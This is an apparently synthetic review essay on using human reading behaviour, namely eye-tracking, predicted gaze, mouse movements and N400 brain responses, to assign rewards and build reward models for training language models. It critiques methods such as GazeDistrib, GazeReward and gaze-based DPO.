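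Reading times also provide only one set of weights per text, so using them to divide scores among tokens divides every kind of score the same way. A developer may score an answer's format and facts separately, and different tokens determine each score. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives each reward its own token weights, and this beat an equal division on average in all three tasks tested.

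People can also say directly where an answer goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark the faulty parts of answers and label the type of fault. They then trained separate reward models that score each sentence or part of a sentence. In one example, about boiling water at high altitude, the first sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and gets −0.5 for accuracy. The second correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets +0.5. Dividing a single score into positive shares could not produce this result, because every share would have the same sign.

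Wu and colleagues found that two workers seldom marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so they applied factual rewards to whole sentences. Marking took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers. In a separate experiment on toxic language, they rewarded GPT-2 after each sentence based on how much it changed a toxicity classifier's score. Toxicity, measured on the worst of four outputs per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.081. It fell only to 0.130 when the model got one score for the whole output.

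### Why the same total can still mislead

When a score $R$ is divided among the tokens of an answer, the rewards add up to $R$ whatever the weights $w_t$ are. If rewards count equally whenever they arrive, every policy therefore has the same average total as before, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for reinforcement learning in general. Even giving the whole score to the first comma would not change which policy is best.

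But the algorithm also has to find that policy. Galliamov and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for their main experiments. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from its own position onward, minus an estimate of those rewards from an extra network called the value network. This makes sense for a robot. Its next move can't change a reward it received a minute ago, so leaving out earlier rewards only removes noise.

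With a divided score, a later token can change an earlier reward. The reward at the first token is $w_1R$, and nobody can calculate it until the answer is complete. $R$ depends on every token, and so does $w_1$, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole answer. For the token at position $t$, PPO counts

$$\sum_{k\ge t}w_kR=R-R\sum_{k<t}w_k$$

and loses the last term, part of which the token may have earned.

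For example, a two-token answer might score 1 if the second token is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first token doesn't affect the score, but readers look at it for longer, so it gets 90 per cent of the weight. When the second token is right, the first token's reward is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. PPO credits the second token with 0.1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, which is a tenth of the incentive it should have. It credits the first token with the full score. The first token's credit averages out over many answers, because that token is equally common in good and bad ones, but until then it adds noise. The value network can't restore the second token's missing 0.9, because it learns to predict only the rewards still to come.

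A weaker incentive slows learning and also changes the policy that training settles on, because the KL penalty doesn't shrink with the incentive. Suppose the starting model chooses the right second token half the time and $\beta$ is 1/4. With the full score, the best policy chooses it 98 per cent of the time. With a tenth of the score, PPO would settle at about 60 per cent.

The update can even point the wrong way if the weights depend on the token. Suppose an answer scores 1 if its second word is exact and 0.5 if that word is vague. People read the exact word quickly, so it gets a tenth of the weight, but they read the vague word slowly, so it gets half. PPO then credits the exact word with 0.1 and the vague one with 0.25, which pushes the policy towards the vague word even though the answer with the exact word still ranks higher.

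The same problem affects GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular alternative with no value network. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. If a developer multiplies the result by token weights, the second token in the example again gets a tenth of the credit it should. *RREDCoT* (2026) raises a related objection, that several GRPO variants reweight rewards in ways that change which policy is best.

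Chan and colleagues claim that dividing the score among tokens by attention leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof relies on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Under this theorem, a developer can choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, called a potential, and reward each token for the change it makes to $\Phi$ without changing which policies are best. Chan and colleagues set $\Phi$ to the final score times the attention on the tokens so far. But both the score and the attention depend on the finished answer, so two answers that begin with the same ten words can have different values of $\Phi$ after those words. $\Phi$ is therefore not a function of the text so far unless the policy always continues in the same way, which it doesn't during training because it samples at random.

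The claim about the best policy is still true, for the simpler reason that each response's total reward stays the same. It holds even when the developer divides the entire score among the tokens and keeps none for the end, as GazeDistrib does, although Chan and colleagues write that their proof fails in that case. But it doesn't follow that dividing the score has no downside, because they train with PPO and so lose part of the score in the way described above.

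A true potential avoids the loss. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) sets the potential to zero at the start and end of a conversation, and pays each turn for the change it makes. The rewards from position $t$ onward then add up to

$$\sum_{k\ge t}r'_k=R-\Phi_{t-1}$$

If $\Phi_{t-1}$ depends only on earlier text, subtracting it doesn't change the average update, as with the baseline in REINFORCE. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) state the general condition in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. Given the text so far, any extra information used to estimate the subtracted amount must be independent of the token being credited. Reading-time shares violate this condition because they come from the finished answer, which includes that token.

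Arjona-Medina and colleagues also show that a token's ideal share is the change it makes to the expected final score. Suppose sentences that begin "Napoleon died in" score 0.4 on average because the policy usually gets the year right. Writing "1815" lowers the expected score to −1, so that token's share is −1.4, while "in" gets about zero because it barely changes the expected score. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that when shares are based on each choice's contribution to the outcome, crediting each choice with only its own share gives the right update on average.

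The difficulty is estimating expected scores. Manvi and colleagues train a language model to do this by showing it other answers to the same prompt, along with their scores. In their example, the policy makes a calculation mistake and later corrects it. The method penalises the mistake and rewards the correction, though readers might well slow down at both.

### Half the steps

Galliamov and colleagues compared GazeDistrib with ordinary PPO, which gives the whole score at the last token. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and measured quality with a separate reward model not used in training. This reward model matches people's choices about 69 per cent of the time on the first data set. The final scores are gains over the starting model, and all figures are averages over three runs.

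| | Steps to convergence, ordinary PPO | Steps to convergence, GazeDistrib | Final score, ordinary PPO | Final score, GazeDistrib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 41 | 22 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 1.22 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral, OpenAssistant data | 53 | 31 | 1.21 ± 0.15 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

The final scores are too close to tell apart, so the benefit is speed. With GRPO, training was about 1.3 times as fast. In the Mistral runs, the score from the separate model rose faster with GazeDistrib, but the reward that PPO was maximising did not, which is puzzling.

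The speed-up appears in both settings, and there is no reason to doubt it. But Galliamov and colleagues changed two things at once by spreading the reward over the answer and using gaze to set each token's share. They did not test equal shares, the same shares in shuffled order, or shares based on word length or the reward model's attention, any of which might have worked just as well.

Splitting the score equally among tokens is the most serious alternative to using reading times to split it. Besides ignoring earlier rewards, PPO usually gives less weight to rewards further ahead and relies on the value network to estimate the rest. If the weight falls by 5 per cent per token, a reward 100 tokens later counts for 0.6 per cent of its size. A final score therefore provides almost no training signal for early tokens until the value network learns to predict it. Spreading the score gives every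 token some feedback from the start, even if the shares carry no information about which tokens earned it.

Chan and colleagues ran this comparison with the same data and starting model as the Llama experiment in the table. The average reward during training was 5.78 when the whole score came at the end, 6.44 when it was split equally among the tokens and 6.55 when it was split according to attention. The equal split therefore achieved about six-sevenths of the gain from the attention-based split. If GazeDistrib's shares are nearly equal, most of its speed-up could also come from simply spreading the score across the tokens.

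Equal shares don't always help. In Chan and colleagues' film review task, equal shares scored lower than a single reward at the end (6.60 against 7.21), and in summarisation the two tied. Cao and colleagues, who used the same dialogue data and a similar model, got a final score of 6.17 with equal shares and 6.93 with the ordinary method. They tested the trained model on new prompts, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged scores over the whole of training, so equal shares may speed up early learning but lower the final score.

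Shuffling the weights among the tokens is the cleanest test of whether their positions matter, because it leaves the reward as spread out as before. Hu and colleagues ran this test on their own method with a 14-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers with reference answers, the model won 49.6 per cent of comparisons with the weights in place, 32.6 per cent with them shuffled, and 37.4 per cent with ordinary GRPO. Their method's whole gain over GRPO therefore depends on the weights' positions, and misplaced weights do worse than GRPO. Nobody has published the same test for gaze-based weights.

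The same comparison shows that plausible token weights often fail. The gradient method from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* had a win rate of 36.4 per cent, no better than ordinary GRPO. The method from *RED* (2024), which rewards each token by how much adding it changes the reward model's score, had a win rate of only 13.2 per cent. That reward resembles the ideal share, but it depends on the reward model scoring unfinished answers sensibly.

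Among tested methods, weights based on surprisal are the most similar to weights based on reading times. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, trained a small model on mathematics problems and gave more credit to tokens that the model itself had found improbable. The model solved 52 per cent of new problems, compared with 62 per cent when all tokens had equal weight. The gap is uncertain because each method was run only once and tested on 200 problems. Surprisal weighting also gave most of the credit to about 5 per cent of the tokens, while weights based on gaze would be much more even. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unexpected tokens decide a score.

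### Is the slow word the faulty word?

Galliamov and colleagues suggest that GazeDistrib works because it favours words that carry more information. They averaged the predicted gaze scores by part of speech across the prompts in the OpenAssistant data. Verbs scored highest at 0.27, followed by nouns at 0.23. Adverbs and adjectives scored around 0.14, punctuation marks 0.13, and numerals and prepositions 0.04 each.

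This ranking is a poor guide to where mistakes are. A wrong dose, date or total is usually an error in a numeral, and a wrong preposition can lead a patient to take a pill before meals instead of after. Yet a comma gets three times the gaze score of a number. The low score for numerals may reflect the predictor's training data more than how people read, since one of its two sources is people reading an Agatha Christie novel, where the plot seldom depends on a figure. The scores are also averages, and an unusual number might score higher. But a developer who uses the predictor gets its scores, even where real readers would behave differently.

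The way a model splits words into tokens can matter more than the gaze scores. Some models split numbers into single digits, so "1815" becomes four tokens, each with its own term in the softmax. A token with a gaze score near zero still contributes about $e^0=1$ to the sum, while "died" contributes only 1.31. In the Napoleon example, GazeDistrib would then give the year 53 per cent of the penalty. Equal shares for each token would give it four-sevenths, or 57 per cent, so the gaze scores still wrongly shift some of the penalty away from the year.

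Skipped words show the same effect. When reading times are scaled from 0 to 0.5, a skipped word has a reading time of zero but still gets 61 per cent as large a share of the score as the word people look at longest. So GazeDistrib can't ignore filler, although ignoring it is one of the main things a developer would want it to do.

Even if each word's share of the score closely followed its reading time, and a faulty word slowed readers down, part of the delay would spill over onto the next word. Smith and Levy found a roughly equal split, so the next word would get about half the penalty. To correct for this, a developer would move some of each word's reading time back to the word before.

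Readers also preview the next word, which calls for the opposite correction. Lee and colleagues added this correction to a reward model that takes predicted reading times as input. They spread each token's time over its neighbours in a bell-shaped curve, whose width on each side was learned in training. The curve was generally wider on the right. In one setting it reached about 0.8 tokens to the left and 3.5 to the right. With the spreading, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 68.4 to 74.7 per cent in one comparison, and by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points in three others.

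So the exact placement of reading times does seem to lose information. But Lee and colleagues predicted choices between whole answers, and smoothing noisy estimates might help with that even if it blurred the position of a mistake. Their curve would also make spillover worse, since it moves a delay that is already one word late even later. Preview and spillover both occur in normal reading, and you can't tell from a reading time how much of it is due to either.

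Readers also tend to pause at the end of a sentence. Psychologists usually explain this pause as the time needed to put the sentence together, and it falls on the last word whatever that word is. Eye-tracking software normally counts a full stop as part of the word before it, but a language model treats it as a separate token, so some of the 0.13 for punctuation may be time that people spent on the preceding word.

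With some faults, even a delay recorded exactly where readers have trouble would fall on the wrong word. In the garden-path sentence "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation", readers get into trouble at "deserves", but an editor would fix the sentence by adding "that" after "showed". If readers go back, total reading time also rises on the earlier words, but penalising those words doesn't indicate that a word is missing.

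Most of these displacements are only a word or two long, so a developer could avoid them by dividing the score among sentences. Wu and colleagues chose sentences for a similar reason, after finding that people agreed on the faulty sentence but not on the exact words. But a sentence's total reading time depends mainly on its length, so long sentences would get most of any reward or penalty. Using the average time per word would remove that effect, leaving a measure of how hard each sentence is to read. That might help if the score was for clarity, but reading difficulty has no obvious connection with a wrong date.

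Asking people to mark faults adds little time to choosing between two answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators read two long answers, highlight what they liked and disliked, give reasons and choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, compared with 419 for the choice alone. The annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so their marks don't settle which token was at fault either, but they do show whether the reader liked or disliked the highlighted words, and why.

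CH-Wang and colleagues used the highlights to have a model with 8 billion parameters rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons it was rated 1634, against 1465 for the same model trained on choices between whole answers. That gap corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of the time, although its margin of error extends almost to zero. A gaze predictor still takes far less human effort than highlighting. An eye-tracker, however, needs a reader, who could highlight the mistakes in another 36 seconds per pair.

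## Do eye movements predict which answer people prefer?

Predicting which of two answers a person will choose requires less precise eye-movement data than locating a wrong word. A delay can fall on the wrong token and still be useful, as long as people read the answers they like differently from the ones they don't. Three data sets show small differences of this kind, but the two recorded in laboratories show opposite effects. People read the better answer faster in one and slower in the other.

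### Slower reading of better answers

*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GREAT, a data set of eye movements from 38 university students, none of them native speakers of English. Each student read 15 pairs of answers, one answer at a time, then saw both together and rated which was better on a five-step scale. The answers averaged 65 words, short enough to fit on one screen, and came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. The researchers discarded 83 pairs because of very long reading times, too few valid gaze points or late ratings, which left 487.

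The main analysis by He and colleagues predicts labels from MT-Bench, not the students' own ratings. MT-Bench is a public collection in which other people had already compared the same answers, and the students agreed with its labels 80 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted a separate regression model for each measure. They call the models linear, but they treat the coefficients as log-odds in their plots and in the last column of the table.

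| Measure for the whole answer | Coefficient | Odds that MT-Bench annotators preferred the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per pixel (logarithm) | +0.885 | 85% higher if the time doubles |
| Number of regressions | +0.015 | 16% higher for ten more regressions |
| Total fixation time (logarithm) | −0.519 | 30% lower if the time doubles |
| Total surprisal under LLaMA-7B | +0.027 | 31% higher for ten more units |

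Slower reading per pixel and more regressions were associated with preferred answers, while longer total fixation time was associated with rejected ones. The result for reading speed contradicts the researchers' hypothesis that faster reading would be associated with better text, although they count it as support.

Text length could explain several of these coefficients, and none of the models includes it. Surprisal here is a sum over the answer and regressions are a count, so both grow with length. If annotators favoured longer answers, as they often do, both coefficients would be positive even if surprisal and rereading had nothing to do with quality. But total fixation time also grows with length, and its coefficient is negative, so a preference for long answers can't explain all the results.

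Time per pixel makes the effect of length harder to isolate. If the pixels measure the size of the text, time per pixel is reading time divided by length, so a regression model that includes both it and total time contains enough information to recover length. This may have happened, because time per pixel and total fixation time explain 6.4 and 1.3 per cent of the variance in the labels separately but 9.1 per cent together, which is more than the sum. But in that case the signs of the effects would suggest that annotators preferred shorter answers, the opposite of what the regressions and surprisal suggest. The data are public, so anyone can add a word count to the models, which should show how much of each effect is due to length.

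The p-values are also too small, because the statistical models allow for differences between students and between the language models that wrote the answers, but not between individual texts. There are nearly a thousand readings but only 39 texts. Total surprisal is a property of the text, so it takes at most 39 different values, yet its p-value is about $10^{-17}$. On held-out data, surprisal alone explained 9.2 per cent of the variance, the three eye-movement measures alone 8.2 per cent, and all four together 12.5 per cent. These figures are too high as well if readings of the same text fell on both sides of the split.

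He and colleagues also checked whether fixation durations followed surprisal word by word. The correlation was 0.072, which is reliably above zero but accounts for about half a per cent of the variance in ranks. This may be partly because the eye-tracker recorded only 60 positions a second, or one every 17 milliseconds, while each bit of surprisal adds only 2 to 4 milliseconds to reading time. The variation in gaze that surprisal doesn't explain could carry other information, but it could equally be noise.

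A second analysis does use the students' own ratings. The researchers trained a small reward model on LLaMA's representation of each answer and its surprisal, then added the eye-movement measures. For strong preferences, about 30 per cent of the data, the best combination raised accuracy from 60.1 to 63.9 per cent, a gain of five or six pairs out of roughly 146. Of the four combinations they tried, two were significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.039 and 0.046). When they trained on all the pairs, the three measures together raised accuracy on strong preferences from 62.2 to 65.4 per cent with one training objective and lowered it from 62.8 to 61.5 per cent with another. I think the benefit is probably a few percentage points, but it could be zero.

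### Faster reading of better answers

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, found the opposite relationship between reading speed and preference. They recorded the eye movements of 24 people comparing pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote the assistant's replies and ranked them. For each of 360 prompts, the researchers picked the two answers furthest apart in the ranking. Each participant judged answers to 30 prompts and could skip prompts they knew too little about.

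People spent longer per word on the rejected answers. The difference in total reading time was 0.20 standard deviations, and the differences in first fixation duration (the length of the first pause on a word) and number of fixations were slightly smaller. If such differences follow a normal distribution, choosing the answer that people read faster per word would identify the preferred one about 58 per cent of the time.

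Length is a problem here too. The preferred answers were much longer, and if people skim parts of a long answer, their average time per word falls regardless of what they think of it. The preferred answers also had slightly longer words, but that should have slowed reading, so it can't explain the result.

"Preferred" and "rejected" again refer to other people's judgements. The participants' own choices matched these OpenAssistant labels in only 58 per cent of trials, and in the other 42 per cent they liked the answer labelled as rejected. If eye movements depended entirely on which answer the reader liked, the measured difference between preferred and rejected answers would be only $0.58-0.42=0.16$ of the real difference between liked and disliked answers. The real difference would then have to be about six times the measured one, or more than a standard deviation, which seems implausibly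 large. More likely, most of the difference comes from the texts themselves and would appear whichever answer the reader chose. Repeating the analysis with the participants' own choices would test this directly, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original labels because developers would train on those.

The researchers also ran a gaze predictor on the same answers. It predicted first fixations 0.22 standard deviations longer on rejected answers than on preferred ones, compared with a recorded difference of 0.18. The predictor had not been trained on data from these readers, so the difference it predicted can only come from the wording. For total reading time, the predicted difference was smaller than the recorded one (0.12 against 0.20). When the researchers kept only the answers that all three assigned participants had judged, all the recorded differences were statistically significant,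 but none of the predicted ones were.

The two laboratories' results therefore conflict on which reading behaviour a developer should reward as the mark of a good answer. The studies differ in their readers, their texts and their unit of speed (pixels in one, words in the other), and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. The conflict matters most when the signal serves as a measure of value, because the developer must then decide beforehand whether it raises or lowers the reward.

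### Mouse movements work better

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports an experiment done outside the laboratory. For its data set, IFLLM, 59 paid online workers asked current language models 1,336 questions. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. For 695 of the questions, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Ten times a second, the website recorded the position of their mouse pointer and, through their own webcams, where they were looking.

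The researchers summarized each recording using features of the whole session, including the time a worker spent on each answer, how far into the answer they got, and their average position in the text during each twentieth of the session. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the preferred answer from these features and the lengths of the question and answers.

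The workers' choices were hard to predict from the text. The answers came from capable models and rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would spot. When asked to pick the better answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the workers 53 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on the text reached about 55 per cent, and the random forest reached 64 per cent.

Behaviour accounts for only part of that gap. The researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the test pairs, which inflates the score. Without feature selection, accuracy was 60.7 per cent. The comparison also changes the type of model, not only the input. When the researchers gave the behavioural features to one of the text models, its accuracy rose from 55.5 to 59.0 per cent. So recorded behaviour probably adds about four or five percentage points here, on a task where the text alone beats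 chance by about five.

The mouse features contributed more than the gaze features. Removing them from the 64 per cent model lowered its score by 3.3 points, while removing the gaze features lowered it by 1.5. This is mainly because long answers overflowed their boxes, so workers had to move the pointer there to scroll, and the pointer then followed their eyes closely. Gaze mattered more for short answers, which workers could read without touching the mouse. Webcams are also crude eye-trackers, so better cameras might narrow the gap.

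Workers spent more time on the answer they preferred and were more likely to read it to the end. These were the most informative features, and they had little to do with difficulty. They are sensible signs of interest, and websites have used similar ones for decades, but they reflect a decision about a whole answer, so a developer can't use them to identify which sentence the reader liked. Some features also include time when workers were already entering their choice, so they may partly record that choice instead of predicting it.

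The layout of the answers also affected how workers read them. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. They looked most at the top middle of the text on the left and at the opening words on the right. A developer who collected gaze data this way would have to randomize the positions, because otherwise a reward model could learn where an answer appeared on the screen.

### Predicted gaze inside a reward model

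In GazeReward, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues use a gaze predictor to estimate one to five measures, such as total reading time and first fixation duration, for each token of the prompt and answer. A small trainable network converts these measures into vectors the same size as the language model's token vectors. One version places the gaze vectors before the text, between two special markers. The other adds each gaze vector to its token's vector. The rest of the reward model works and trains as usual, while the gaze predictor stays fixed.

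The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. HelpSteer2 is another public collection of preference data. The last column gives the best of several versions for each model.

| | Text only | With predicted gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant, Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| OpenAssistant, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| OpenAssistant, Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 |
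| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Picking the best version after the test makes the method look somewhat better than it is. With only 416 and 364 test pairs, each percentage is also uncertain by two or three points. But all the versions beat the text-only model in both collections, so the improvement looks real.

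The text-only models are notably weak. On HelpSteer2 they barely beat chance. On RewardBench, a separate test with 2,985 items, the text-only models trained on OpenAssistant scored 41.2, 46.9 and 50.9 per cent, and adding predicted gaze raised all three to between 58 and 61 per cent. The researchers attribute the low baselines to small models and little training data. That would explain a score near 50, but a score of 41 means the model had learned to rely on a cue that favoured the wrong answers on the new test. Almost any change that stopped it relying on that cue would have raised its score.

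### What a prediction can add

It isn't obvious why predicted gaze should help at all. Write $C$ for a person's choice between the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the prompt $x$, and $\hat g$ for the predicted gaze. The predictor calculates $\hat g$ from the text, so once we know the text, learning $\hat g$ tells us nothing more about the choice:

$$\hat g=f(x,y_1,y_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(C\mid x,y_1,y_2,\hat g)=P(C\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

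Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer the first answer and 40 per cent the second. Predictions of individual choices based only on the text can then be correct at most 60 per cent of the time. Gaze predicted from the text is subject to this limit because it is identical for both groups of readers. Recorded gaze is not, because it also depends on the reader. Someone who skips the end of the first answer, or rereads a sentence in the second, reveals something that isn't in the text. The possible gain in accuracy depends on how much readers disagree, and the 58 per cent agreement in the OASST-ETC data suggests that they disagree a lot.

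The equation describes an ideal reward model that has already learned everything the text implies about people's choices. A real one is trained on a few thousand preference pairs. Predicted gaze can add information from other data, because the gaze predictor was trained on recordings of other people reading other texts. It may have learned, for instance, that a string of rare words slows people down. Without this learned prior, a reward model would need many preference pairs to learn that readers dislike such strings. The advantage should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows, because the model can then learn the same thing directly.

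Predicted gaze could also help for reasons unrelated to reading. The method adds a trainable network and, in one version, extra positions for the language model to compute with. Extra inputs can act like noise that keeps a large model from memorising a small data set. One of the two gaze predictors gives a value to the first token of each word and zero to the rest, so it marks where words begin. Two quite different predictors, with one, two or five measures, all produced broadly similar gains. That result fits these explanations at least as well as it fits the idea that predicted gaze provides a detailed record of attention.

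A developer could separate the possibilities by retraining the same reward model, each time with a different simple replacement for the gaze values.

| Replacement for the gaze values | What it would mean if the gain remained |
| --- | --- |
| The same constant for every token | The extra network and positions produce the gain |
| The answer's own values in shuffled order | It doesn't matter which words the predictor marks as slow |
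| Word length, word frequency and a small model's surprisal | The developer doesn't need eye-tracking data |
| For recorded gaze, another person's recording of the same answer | The signal describes the text and not this reader's view of it |

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compare their method only with a model that has no gaze input, so we can't use their results to distinguish a learned prior from a side effect. The last row matters most for the hope that gaze reveals what a particular reader thought. It wouldn't require a new experiment, because on average about 17 people read each text in GREAT.

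### Blurring the gaze improves it

The closest thing to such a control is the experiment in which Lee and colleagues spread predicted reading times over neighbouring tokens. In their main comparison, on OpenAssistant with Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 69.2 to 74.8 per cent. The 69.2 comes from GazeReward with each reading time left on its own token. Because neither score is from a text-only model, the comparison measures the effect of spreading but doesn't show whether predicted gaze improves on text alone.

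The share of token $j$'s reading time that goes to token $i$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ takes one value to the left of token $j$ and another to the right. With the average widths learned in this setting, 0.80 and 3.47, a token keeps less than a fifth of its own reading time and passes about 70 per cent of it to the tokens on its right.

The lopsided shape, meant to imitate human vision, turned out to matter little.

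| Treatment of predicted reading times | Accuracy, average of six runs | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left on their own tokens | 69.2% | 4.9 |
| Spread evenly, one token left and four right | 70.2% | 1.2 |
| Bell curve, fixed widths in the ratio 1 to 4 | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| Bell curve, same learned width on both sides | 74.2% | 1.9 |
| Bell curve, separate learned widths | 74.8% | 1.3 |

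A symmetric curve, which doesn't match how people see text, came within 0.6 points of the asymmetric one, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve extended further to the left than to the right, yet accuracy rose from 59.5 to 62.6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetry can't explain the whole gain.

With the symmetric curve, each token keeps only about 12 per cent of its own reading time. The reward model does better with a smoothed pattern of slow and fast stretches than with an estimate for each word. This counts against the idea that gaze-based reward models will lead to token-level feedback, although the smoothing may just average out the predictor's errors. A few failed runs could also partly explain the lower average without spreading, since the standard deviations show that those results varied widely between runs. Lee and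 colleagues point out that smoothing makes training more stable.

Their largest gain is the hardest to attribute to human attention. On UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 pairs, spreading raised accuracy from 65.7 to 74.2 per cent. The ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI model, so there was no human rater whose attention the gaze values could reflect. A prior about readability could still help if the AI model, like people, favours readable text. But since the method gained most on ratings made by an AI, much of its success probably comes from something other than human attention.

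### Training on pairs without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives $R=\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula:

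$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(d_c-d_r)}},\qquad d=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training raises this probability for each pair in the data by making the policy more likely to produce the preferred answer, and less likely to produce the rejected one, than it was before training. Each pair contributes only a label for which answer was preferred. Researchers have used eye movements to supply this label and to supplement it.

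The IFLLM researchers used DPO to train eight small models, with one to four billion parameters, on their random forest's predictions for the 695 side-by-side comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Labels predicted from mouse and gaze together improved the score by 0.19 points, compared with 0.35 without gaze and 0.11 without mouse. Labels from a text-only reward model improved it by 0.12, and the workers' own stated preferences by 0.11. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gain from dropping gaze is too large to be chance in the scoring, although it comes from a single, small set of preferences. The researchers suspect that noise in the webcam gaze data hurt the models' longer answers.

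Surprisingly, predicted choices train a model better than the choices themselves. The researchers' explanation is that the forest also produces a confidence score for each prediction, and their version of DPO gives more weight to confident labels. A small check with human judges supports the behavioural labels, at least against text-only ones. On 30 prompts answered by one of the eight models, people scored the version trained on mouse and gaze data 0.38 points above the model it started from, and the version trained on text-only labels 0.41 points below it. GPT-4.1-mini had scored both versions 0.47 points above the starting model.

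An earlier attempt used gaze to build the preference pairs themselves. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, a 2024 workshop paper, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues ranked texts using eye-tracking data and used the ranking as DPO feedback for writing text with a chosen sentiment. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is tied to one task and one data set, and that a ranking discards much of the information in the eye-tracking data. A more basic difficulty is deciding which reading behaviour indicates preference. For general answers, GREAT and OASST-ETC support opposite choices.

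*AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) keeps the human label and uses gaze to indicate how different the two texts are. In its grammatical acceptability task, the model has to pick the grammatical one of two versions of a sentence. This task suits eye-movement data because people pause longer and go back more often when they hit a grammatical error, and the disruption tends to be greater for worse errors. The recordings cover 153 sentence pairs and 38 readers, each of whom saw only one version of any sentence.

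The researchers add a term to the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each pair, they take the policy's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, $h_1$ and $h_0$, and lists of eye-movement measures from people who read them, $g_1$ and $g_0$:

$$\ell=\cos(h_1,h_0)\,\lVert g_1-g_0\rVert$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the model represents the two sentences almost identically. If readers' eye movements differed a lot between the sentences, the loss is then high, and training pushes the representations apart. With a cosine of 0.8, for example, a gaze distance of 3 adds 2.4 to the loss before weighting, and a distance of 0.5 adds 0.4. Bondar and colleagues report that a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters classified sentences better when they trained it with this term.

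Because nobody read both versions, each gaze distance compares two different people. A slow reader paired with a fast one produces a large distance even if the sentences are equally easy. The researchers draw 20 such pairings at random for each sentence pair, which evens out some of this variation, but even two copies of the same sentence would have a distance above zero. One could test what gaze contributes by replacing every distance with the same constant. The term would then push all pairs apart equally, and any advantage of the real distances over the constant would come from the gaze data.

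Swapping the two sentences, along with their readers' eye movements, also leaves the cosine and the distance in the formula unchanged. The eye movements can therefore set how strongly the model separates two sentences, but the model still has to learn from the human label which one is grammatical.

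## Do reading times and the N400 register falsehood?

People's eyes and brains respond to some false statements. The response depends on what the reader already believes, and it is weak or absent when the reader misses the mistake. A false sentence can be grammatical and pleasant to read, so it may not make readers stumble the way a grammatical error does for most of them.

### Yellow trains and white trains

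The best-known evidence that the N400 registers falsehood comes from a 2004 Dutch experiment. Thirty people read sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", which Dutch readers know to be true. In other versions, the trains were white, which is possible but false, or sour, which makes no sense. The words appeared one at a time, 600 milliseconds apart, and there were 40 sentences of each kind.

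Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", starting about 300 milliseconds after the word appeared, and the effect of "sour" was only slightly larger than that of "white". If readers had to work out what a sentence meant before comparing it with the facts, the response to "white" should have started later than the response to "sour".

The N400 responds to falsehood quickly, but it barely distinguishes a false word from a senseless one. The researchers also found a burst of fast brain waves, at 35 to 45 cycles per second, that followed false words but not senseless ones. This burst would be useful as a specific marker of falsehood. However, Metzner, von der Malsburg and colleagues, in *Brain responses to world-knowledge violations*, looked for it in two German experiments and found it in neither.

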